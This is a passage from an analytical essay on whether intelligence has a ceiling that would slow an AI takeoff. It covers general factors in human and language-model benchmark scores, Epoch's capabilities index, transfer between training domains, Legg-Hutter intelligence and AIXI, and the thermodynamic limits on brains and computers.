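where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the levels that each ability would reach alone and $m$ is the strength of the help. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ vary independently and by the same amount, the two abilities correlate at $2m/(1+m^2)$, which is 0.38 when $m$ is 0.2. Raising $K_1$ by one point then raises the first ability by 1.04 points and the second by 0.21. The improvement spreads although there is no $g$ to turn up, but it shrinks as it spreads. If $m$ were 1 or more, there would be no level at which the abilities settled, and both would grow without limit. Human development is evidently on the stable side of that line.

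In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway returned to Thomson's idea with process overlap theory. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes it as a version of the sampling model with two kinds of process. Executive processes, which direct attention and keep information in mind, are used in almost every kind of test, while other processes serve only one domain. Kovacs and Conway treat the executive processes as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the pieces of a spatial puzzle will fail it however good their spatial processing is. On this theory, strengthening a weak executive process could improve many abilities together, but only until some other process became the limit.

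All four theories account for the correlations, but they predict different results if one thing in the mind improved. Spearman's theory predicts that nearly every ability would improve, Thomson's predicts that hardly any would, and the other two fall in between.

The disagreement about what happens inside one person is hard to settle partly because the correlations compare people with each other. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a common intelligence test, notes that the theory of general intelligence treats a statistical factor as a process within the individual, which is controversial. By analogy, expensive hotels tend to have better beds, food and plumbing than cheap ones. A factor analysis of hotels would surely find a general factor of quality, even though fixing a hotel's plumbing doesn't improve its food.

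So $g$ is fairly weak evidence about takeoff. It makes fully separate abilities unlikely, but it can't show whether there is a single thing that could be improved to raise them all. Finding out requires changing one thing and seeing what else changes, which is hard to do with people and much easier with software.

### One large factor in AI models

The AI version of these studies compares models rather than people, using benchmarks as the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

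*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next piece of a text). They had only 29 models, a very small sample for factor analysis, so they ran a Bayesian version as a check. The factors overlapped a good deal. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling.

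In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found one dominant factor in several hundred models' scores on 12 tests. It accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. A single factor didn't fit the scores well on its own, so they settled on a bifactor model, in which a score can depend on both the general factor and a narrower factor unrelated to it. The narrower factor was weaker and linked tests of knowledge with tests of reading and writing.

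The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies an AI evaluation project, cites these as conflicting results, but they conflict less than they appear to. Three correlated factors can have a general factor above them, as verbal and spatial ability do in people. The bifactor model forces the factors to be uncorrelated, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as unlikely to be true of real capabilities. The number of factors found depends partly on the assumptions of the analysis.

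Later analyses mostly agree that the general factor is large. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that the first component captured about 80% of the variance among openly available models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70%, but two more factors were also larger than random data would produce.

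The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), where the first component captured 90% of the variance. This is well above what is typical of people, but the analysis used only 19 models and five benchmarks, two of which test mathematics. The paper also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge and was not one of the five. A different choice of benchmarks could easily have produced a smaller general factor.

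There may also be more than one broad factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scores 83 models on creative work in six domains and finds one factor that explains 81.5% of the variance. After the paper removes whatever fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) can predict, one factor still explains 76.8% of the remaining variance. Creativity may therefore be separate from general ability. But the measure of fluid reasoning may also be too crude to remove general ability completely, which seems at least as likely to me because the two percentages are so similar.

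### How Epoch builds its index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this regularity to put all models on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which resembles a theory that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

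$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

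Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, with no assumptions about release dates or computing power. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark still get comparable values, as long as other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum, although every benchmark in it does. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

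The index can't show that abilities are separate, because its formula assumes a single dimension and gives each model one number. The evidence for that dimension is how closely the predicted scores match the real ones. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the match is very good. A principal component analysis of much the same data gives weaker support for a single dimension, since the first component captures about half the variance.

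The second component in that analysis was only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the author immediately recognised this profile as that of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models were all Claudes, and GPT-5 was at the other end.

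Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) tested this more directly. Epoch kept the benchmark difficulties and slopes from its main index and recalculated each model's capability using only benchmarks in one field. Claude models scored above their general level in software engineering in most generations, and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

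A single dimension works much less well when people are included alongside models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore uses four dimensions, which predicted held-out scores far better than one did. By late August 2026 the best models were above every group of human experts on the scientific knowledge axis and below them on the abstract puzzle axis. However, only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the researchers had to add assumptions about who should outperform whom to get a single set of axes from the analysis.

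### Shared ability or shared inputs

A correlation between benchmarks could arise because one ability helps with all of them, or because developers improve many abilities at the same time. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, developers can only raise the one underlying ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, each ability takes its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

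An AI model's abilities share two obvious inputs, the model's size and its training. Burnell and colleagues found that comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values in its network). Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that within a family of similar models, the main components of ability rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

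Correlations between benchmarks also depend heavily on the range of models sampled. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, 0.79 within the same category and 0.68 across categories, but warns that the figures depend on which models were tested on each benchmark. One of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in age in the same order.

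The correlation between two benchmarks can depend heavily on how much the sampled models differ in general level. Suppose each score is the sum of the model's general level and a part specific to the benchmark, which has a standard deviation of 1. In a sample that covers many years, the general level might have a standard deviation of 3, and two benchmarks would correlate at 9/10, or 0.9. Among the leading models of a single season, the general level might have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation would fall to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the abilities are just as separate as in the first sample.

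The correlation still matters for takeoff. If bigger training runs raise many abilities together, as Alexander argues, the premise that engineers must improve each part separately is false for that method, whether or not the abilities have anything else in common. But if scores rise together because one company pays for separate training data in law, chip design and spreadsheets, the premise could still be true. Epoch considers Claude's profile a bit of evidence for the contingent world, and thinks heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence. But it notes that the specialised training might also carry over to other tasks.

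### Uneven profiles

AI systems often have a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure this profile using the structure of human intelligence tests. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Ten components each make up 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

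GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for vision and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from one session to the next. The total weights each ability equally, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary, so the separate scores are more informative than the total. The GPT-5 results are also more than a year old, and several generations of models have followed.

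GPT-4 also scored zero for memory storage, which helps explain how a jagged profile can coexist with a large general factor. Correlations depend on differences between models, so a test that every model fails completely adds nothing to them. A factor analysis could therefore find that one factor explains nearly all the variation in scores, even if every model had the same severe weakness.

Leading models also rank differently from test to test. In OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scores 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, with tools allowed. But Astra leads 97.6% to 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 64.6% to 52.6% on a test of scientific work at a computer terminal.

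The next generation of models was no more uniform. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first overall in November, with GPT-6.2 Astra second but ahead in robotics and in building 3D scenes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, put Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven demanding fields, with 19.3% to Fable's 16.4%, but called it bad at software engineering. Some of the unevenness reflects what developers allow, since the paper also reports that safety filters lower some scores. A model that refuses a task in biology or cybersecurity gets no marks for it.

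Swaps like these are compatible with a strong general factor. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks means that two models picked at random will swap order nearly a quarter of the time, and models of similar overall ability will swap more often.

Changes from one version of a model to the next are better evidence, because the developer is the same and much of the training probably is too. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the overall index but no higher on the coding index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points overall but lost three in coding, mostly because it left out key facts when answering questions about software.

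### Training in one field and testing in another

Because researchers choose what a model trains on, they can test whether training in one ability improves others, which correlations alone can't show. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues did this for program code in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024). Compared with training on text alone, adding code to the initial training improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%. The gain in programming was much larger, at twelvefold.

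In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways, and found that the method affected how far the gains spread. When the model learned by imitating worked solutions, it often lost some of its general abilities. When it learned by reinforcement, which means trying out answers and getting a reward for correct ones, the improvement spread much more widely.

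How much training in one field improves another also depends on the field being improved. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on six kinds of problem. The models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when trained in other fields, but needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The researchers attribute this to the models' initial training, which included a lot of mathematics, code and science and much less of the rest. If this holds for larger systems, an AI that trained itself to program better might also become better at mathematics with little extra training, but it would have to work separately on anything its original data had covered thinly.

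Robot control may be an exception. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The newer model reportedly improved even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for, and it beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. That would be impressive transfer, but people outside Anthropic don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell how different the robot tasks were from what the model had practised.

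## Whether intelligence has a maximum in theory

The ceiling argument assumes that intelligence has a maximum. Nobody can prove or refute this without an exact definition of intelligence, which has to specify how much each task counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such weighting would be arbitrary. The best-known attempt at a definition includes every task that a computer program could set and weights them with a formula. Under this definition, intelligence has a maximum, and we can describe the agent that reaches it.

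### The Legg-Hutter measure

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads correctly. With fair coins, the best agent guesses one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

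The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of its results in all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

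Simple worlds therefore count the most, whereas the no free lunch theorem counts all possible problems equally. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A crude program that kept a table of the reward each action usually brought would score higher.

No agent can score more than 1 on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because the weights add up to at most 1 and they only allow environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit is partly a mathematical convenience, since they capped the rewards to keep the sums finite, not because of any discovery about minds.

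The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, giving simpler ones higher probabilities. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, considers every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) explains that the theory assumes infinite computing power.

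In theory, real programs can still get as close to the maximum as we like. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for a version of the measure in which distant rewards count for less. The proof uses a program that stores AIXI's early moves in a table and acts arbitrarily afterwards. But if the environment can send ten different signals at each step, a table covering the first hundred moves needs about $10^{100}$ rows, and the observable universe contains only around $10^{80}$ atoms. There is also no general method for working out the table's entries.

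### Who gets the highest score

The length $K$ of the shortest program for something depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 100 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about $10^{30}$.

Leike and Hutter construct a language in which a very short program describes a world that punishes an agent forever if it departs from a chosen routine. If we measure intelligence using that language, an agent that follows the routine scores close to the maximum, even if the routine is to do nothing. An AIXI that forms its expectations in such a language can score close to the minimum on a measure based on an ordinary language. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

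Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory rule for telling a natural language from an unnatural one, and the best attempt to find one failed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if it starts with a bad set of weights. Choosing a language is therefore another form of the problem of how to weight tasks. Every language gives a maximum, but the choice of language determines which agent reaches it and what all the other agents score.

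### Hutter's three worlds

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, says that an upper bound on intelligence would at face value make an intelligence explosion impossible. He tests this on imaginary worlds, including one that consists only of tic-tac-toe. No explosion can happen there, because several strategies never lose, and a program can easily learn one by playing against itself, after which it cannot improve.

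A world of chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. But this takes far too much computation to be practical, so programs can keep getting better without reaching the maximum. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player, and even harder games are easy to invent.

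Hutter thinks the scale of intelligence may have no upper end in the real world, which is vastly richer than chess, though he admits this is hard to make rigorous. If the Legg-Hutter measure is right and the scale does have an upper end, he suggests that a tiny lead might decide which agents survive or gain power in a society where all of them are close to AIXI. He compares this to a race decided by a split second, but calls the analogy weak.

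### Reading speed off a scale

Hutter also uses chess to show how much depends on the choice of scale. Let perfect play be an intelligence of 1, and suppose that at time $t$ the best program has an intelligence of $I = t$. Its intelligence rises steadily towards 1 and nothing explodes. Now measure the same programs by

$$A = \frac{1}{1-I}$$

At times 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, the new scores are 2, 4 and 8, and they go to infinity as $t$ approaches 1. The programs keep the same ranking and play the same games.

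According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a quantity can become infinite in a finite time only if its growth compounds infinitely many times in that period. Hutter's programs meet this condition on the new scale, where they double infinitely often before $t$ reaches 1. Even the law of growth changes. On the original scale the programs improve at a constant rate, but on the new one

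$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^2$$

so the better they are, the faster they seem to improve. Someone who saw only this equation might infer that the programs were improving themselves, when they could just as well be the work of human engineers making steady progress.

Hutter finds the original chess scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more is only slightly more intelligent. Whether this is true depends on what the score measures. Suppose $I$ is the chance that an agent gets one step of a task right. Then $1/(1-I)$ is the average number of steps it takes to reach its first mistake, which is also a sensible thing to measure. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 is small on the first scale, but it raises the chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake from 37% to 90%. A small gain near the maximum of one scale can therefore greatly increase what an agent gets done.

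### Hutter's conclusion

Like Chalmers, Hutter separates speed from intelligence. If an agent and its surroundings speed up together, the agent can't detect the change. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions, although limited information may restrict what it can do. Minds at maximum intelligence could differ only in speed and available information. If people were not far below that maximum, we could record such minds and understand them by playing the recording in slow motion.

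Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of the intelligence scale. He sees no good argument that they are, and he finds it plausible that much more intelligent machines could exist. But he can't rule out that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals. He notes that a lot of behaviour that seemed irrational turned out to be rational after somebody identified the right goal.

He ends by predicting that this century may see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity. In the scenario he considers most likely, computing power grows faster than exponentially, which makes an explosion in speed inevitable but not an explosion in intelligence. He says that AIXI's existence appears to imply an upper bound on intelligence, "but this is not necessarily so".

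### Deutsch's universal explainers

A different argument holds that humans have already reached the maximum in one respect, the range of things a mind can understand. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, claims in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if all we lack is speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries.

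In *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why AIs will not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch answered, much like Hassabis, that a brain can run any program a computer can, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and we could extend both with the same technology the AIs use. Even if some thoughts needed special hardware, such as a part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight, he argued that a person who lacked it could use an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. He concluded that AIs and humans have the same range.

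Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said the obstacle, unless they have brain damage, is in their software, meaning their ideas, culture and interests. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families who still get very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some unidentified trait, which is possible but not very convincing.

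A more basic problem is that a person who can run any program, given enough time, might still be unable to find the right one or understand what it does. A reader's comment on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of a child who has learned to manipulate symbols and could carry out any computation by following the rules, but would have no idea why he was doing it. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, imagines an ant with billions of years to live and galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

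Even if Deutsch is right, his is a weak argument against fast takeoff. Two minds that can understand the same things can still differ enormously in speed, memory and reliability. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall calculated in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that a human-level program on a computer a thousand times faster could produce a human's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. People might eventually be able to understand all of it, but a fast takeoff would be over long before they did. Deutsch proposes speeding up human brains as well, but that would have to happen just as quickly, and Patel doubted that it would be easy.

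Universality may even make speed more important. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, because a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. But on Deutsch's view, the dog fails because it can't create explanations. A person or an AI can create them and is limited only by time and memory, so thinking faster would help.

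### Hall's threshold

Hall asks whether a learner above some level of ability can keep improving itself without limit. The ability to build an equal is not enough for this. Humans might build a human-level AI, which could build another, and so on forever, without any of them being better than the last.

There is some evidence against such a level. Every animal we know of stops learning at some point, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. The self-improving programs AM and Eurisko made progress at first, then stalled. Fast learning also requires built-in assumptions about what to look for, which restrict what the learner can find. But Hall argues that if every search for improvements eventually stalled, evolution would have stopped at single-celled life.

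He finds science the most persuasive example. Individual scientists become less open to new ideas, and then they age and die, but the scientific community replaces its theories and has no visible upper limit on what it can learn. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that imitates the whole community. Science may have a limit that it hasn't reached yet, but the example is still a fair answer to anyone who infers a low maximum for intelligence from the limits of individual minds.

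Hall suspected that the average person is just below the threshold. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. He still expected a slower takeoff than others did, because he thought a takeoff would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. The forecast about programming looks poor now that software engineering is one of the things AI models do best. A community would also not take long to assemble once one good enough program existed, if there were enough computers to run the copies.

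Like Deutsch, Hall concludes that machines will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively". He thinks this gives people reason to hope they can understand what machines discover, but he still thinks unlimited self-improvement is possible.

### Problems too hard for any computer

In 2016, Walsh expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he thought runaway growth was improbable. One of his reasons comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Some problems can't be solved by any program, however fast the computer. For example, no program can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop.

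Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest tour of 10 cities has 181,440 possible tours, and with 20 cities there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$. If the work doubles with each item added to a problem, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Walsh concludes that even exponential improvement in machines is not enough to solve such problems in a reasonable time. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) answered all six of Walsh's arguments and came to similar conclusions, but gave more weight to the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

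The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applies the same reasoning to the design of minds. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. The 70% seems to come from $\sqrt{2}/2$, which assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can build a mind with an intelligence of at most 1, but the team in Naam's example has built a mind with an intelligence of 2.

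Naam's follow-up starts from a more sensible assumption, that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2. If the work a designer can do is proportional to its intelligence, each generation is related to the next by

$$I_{n+1} = 2\sqrt{I_n}$$

Intelligence then goes from 1 to 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and never exceeds 4. This ceiling holds only for a fixed amount of computing power, as Naam's model assumes. Doubling the computing power raises the limit to 8 if it doubles the work each designer can do.

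Gwern reconstructs the general argument as a chain of premises. Intelligent agents mostly face problems that are hard in this technical sense, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards, which have little effect in the long run. Gwern thinks each of these premises is questionable or false.

The proofs of difficulty usually concern finding the exact best answer in the worst case, and an agent seldom needs that. Gwern's example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world. The number of possible tours has more than eleven million digits. By 2007, researchers had found a tour at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Mathematicians can establish this without knowing the shortest tour, by proving that no tour is shorter than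 a certain length and comparing the best tour found with that length.

An agent can also avoid a hard problem by changing it. For example, warehouse robots that navigate poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. Efficient programs and specialised chips can run many times faster than ordinary ones, even though the work still grows just as quickly with the size of the problem, and a powerful agent can acquire more computers. Gwern also quotes Scott Aaronson, who says that robots wouldn't need perfect solutions to defeat humanity, only better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones evolution gave us.

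Walsh had anticipated part of this reply. He grants that much of AI applies rules of thumb to problems that are intractable in the worst case, but he says that these rules have limits too and that some problems are hard to solve even approximately. The travelling salesman problem shows that he is right. If the distances come from a map, efficient methods can guarantee a nearly optimal tour, but if they are arbitrary numbers, no efficient method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, which few computer scientists believe.

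*10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has nothing practical to say about the limits of AI or humans. A reader's comment on *Complexity no Bar to AI* is closer to the truth in treating complexity as a decent guide to how hard a problem is, especially when it measures the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. But an argument for a low ceiling on intelligence would have to show that the problems that matter are hard in this sense and that people already solve them about as well as any machine could, and neither Walsh nor Naam shows that.

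### The distance from humans to the maximum

No intelligence could shorten this traveling salesman tour by more than 0.0474%, so almost no improvement is possible on that problem. Researchers get such a figure by comparing the length of the tour they found with a proven lower limit on the length of the shortest tour.

AIXI provides an upper limit for intelligence as a whole, but nobody knows what a human would score. *Universal Intelligence* suggests that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. Experiments could give only a rough estimate of a human's score, since they can cover only a finite sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

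The proof that AIXI has the highest score doesn't show how far below it humans are. If a human scored 90% of AIXI's score, no machine could beat us by more than about 11% on this scale. If a human scored a millionth of it, there would be room for almost a millionfold improvement. A different choice of programming language could turn one case into the other. Walsh lists limits on intelligence among his reasons to doubt a runaway explosion, but he sees no reason to think that humans are at or close to the limit, and little reason to think that the limit is far above us.

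## Limits set by physics, brains and available information

Nobody knows how far people are from AIXI, but researchers can measure how far a brain is from the limits set by physics, which are expressed in joules and operations per second.

### Landauer's bound and Lloyd's limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy needed to erase a bit. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the total number of possible states shrink, so the surroundings must gain what the bit lost, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is

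$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. The bound applies only to erasing. A "reversible" computer, which never throws information away, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a practical one.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a system with average energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ logical operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, about $10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. If we count all the energy in its mass, a kilogram of matter can perform at most $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations per second.

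The table compares a brain with a data centre that draws a gigawatt. It assumes that the brain's synapses (the junctions between neurons) carry a total of $10^{14}$ signals per second, and that the data centre has a million chips, each using a kilowatt, including cooling, and performing $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| | Brain | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 W | 1 GW |
| Operations per second | $10^{14}$ | $10^{21}$ |
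| Energy per operation | $2\times10^{-13}$ J | $10^{-12}$ J |
| Energy per operation, as a multiple of Landauer's bound for one bit | 67 million | 340 million |

The two columns are only roughly comparable because a synapse and a chip do different things in one operation. Both kinds of operation involve many bits. Lloyd's limit is much further away, allowing a 1.4 kg brain $7.6\times10^{50}$ operations per second, more than $10^{36}$ times what the brain does. But a computer at that limit would have to use its entire mass as energy, and a kilogram holds about as much as a large hydrogen bomb releases, so the limit has no practical bearing on takeoff.

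### Cannell's argument from the efficient brain

Landauer's bound might matter more. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell, an AI engineer, quotes this claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and says it is badly wrong. He had already given his reasons in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) and explained how they bear on takeoff. If the brain is a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could improve a millionfold after machines match the brain. That improvement might take two decades at the ordinary pace, but an intelligence explosion could achieve it much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, hardware will have little room to improve after machines match it.

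Cannell says that at 0.02 electronvolts per bit, close to Landauer's minimum, random heat puts the bit in the wrong state 49% of the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is 1%, and a very reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt, some fifty times the minimum. He treats a wire as a row of switches, each about a nanometre long and using about 1 electronvolt to pass a bit along, and estimates that all the brain's wiring needs about one watt. He also thinks a synapse does something like an eight-bit multiplication. Doing this with noisy electric charges takes about 100,000 of them, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. By his count the brain runs on 10 watts, so it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

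Neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Cannell thinks this slowness is efficient, because a slow brain can use an enormous memory all at once. A brain running at a chip's speed would need about 10 megawatts and, at its present size, would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

### Objections to the physics

The forum user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that these limits come from engineering, not thermodynamics. A reliable bit needs more energy to store, but a machine can recover part of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy. The minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with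 about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports on a contest to check Cannell's physics. One entrant calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry data while losing only about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules Cannell gave as a lower bound. Steven Byrnes, another winner, objected to treating a wire as a row of separate bits. The voltage rises along the entire length of a short wire at almost the same moment, so no energy is used to copy a bit from one segment to the next. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, ended up "much more skeptical". The cable is a good counterexample to a supposed law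 of physics, but it is a couple of centimetres thick, so it doesn't show that wires on a chip could do as well.

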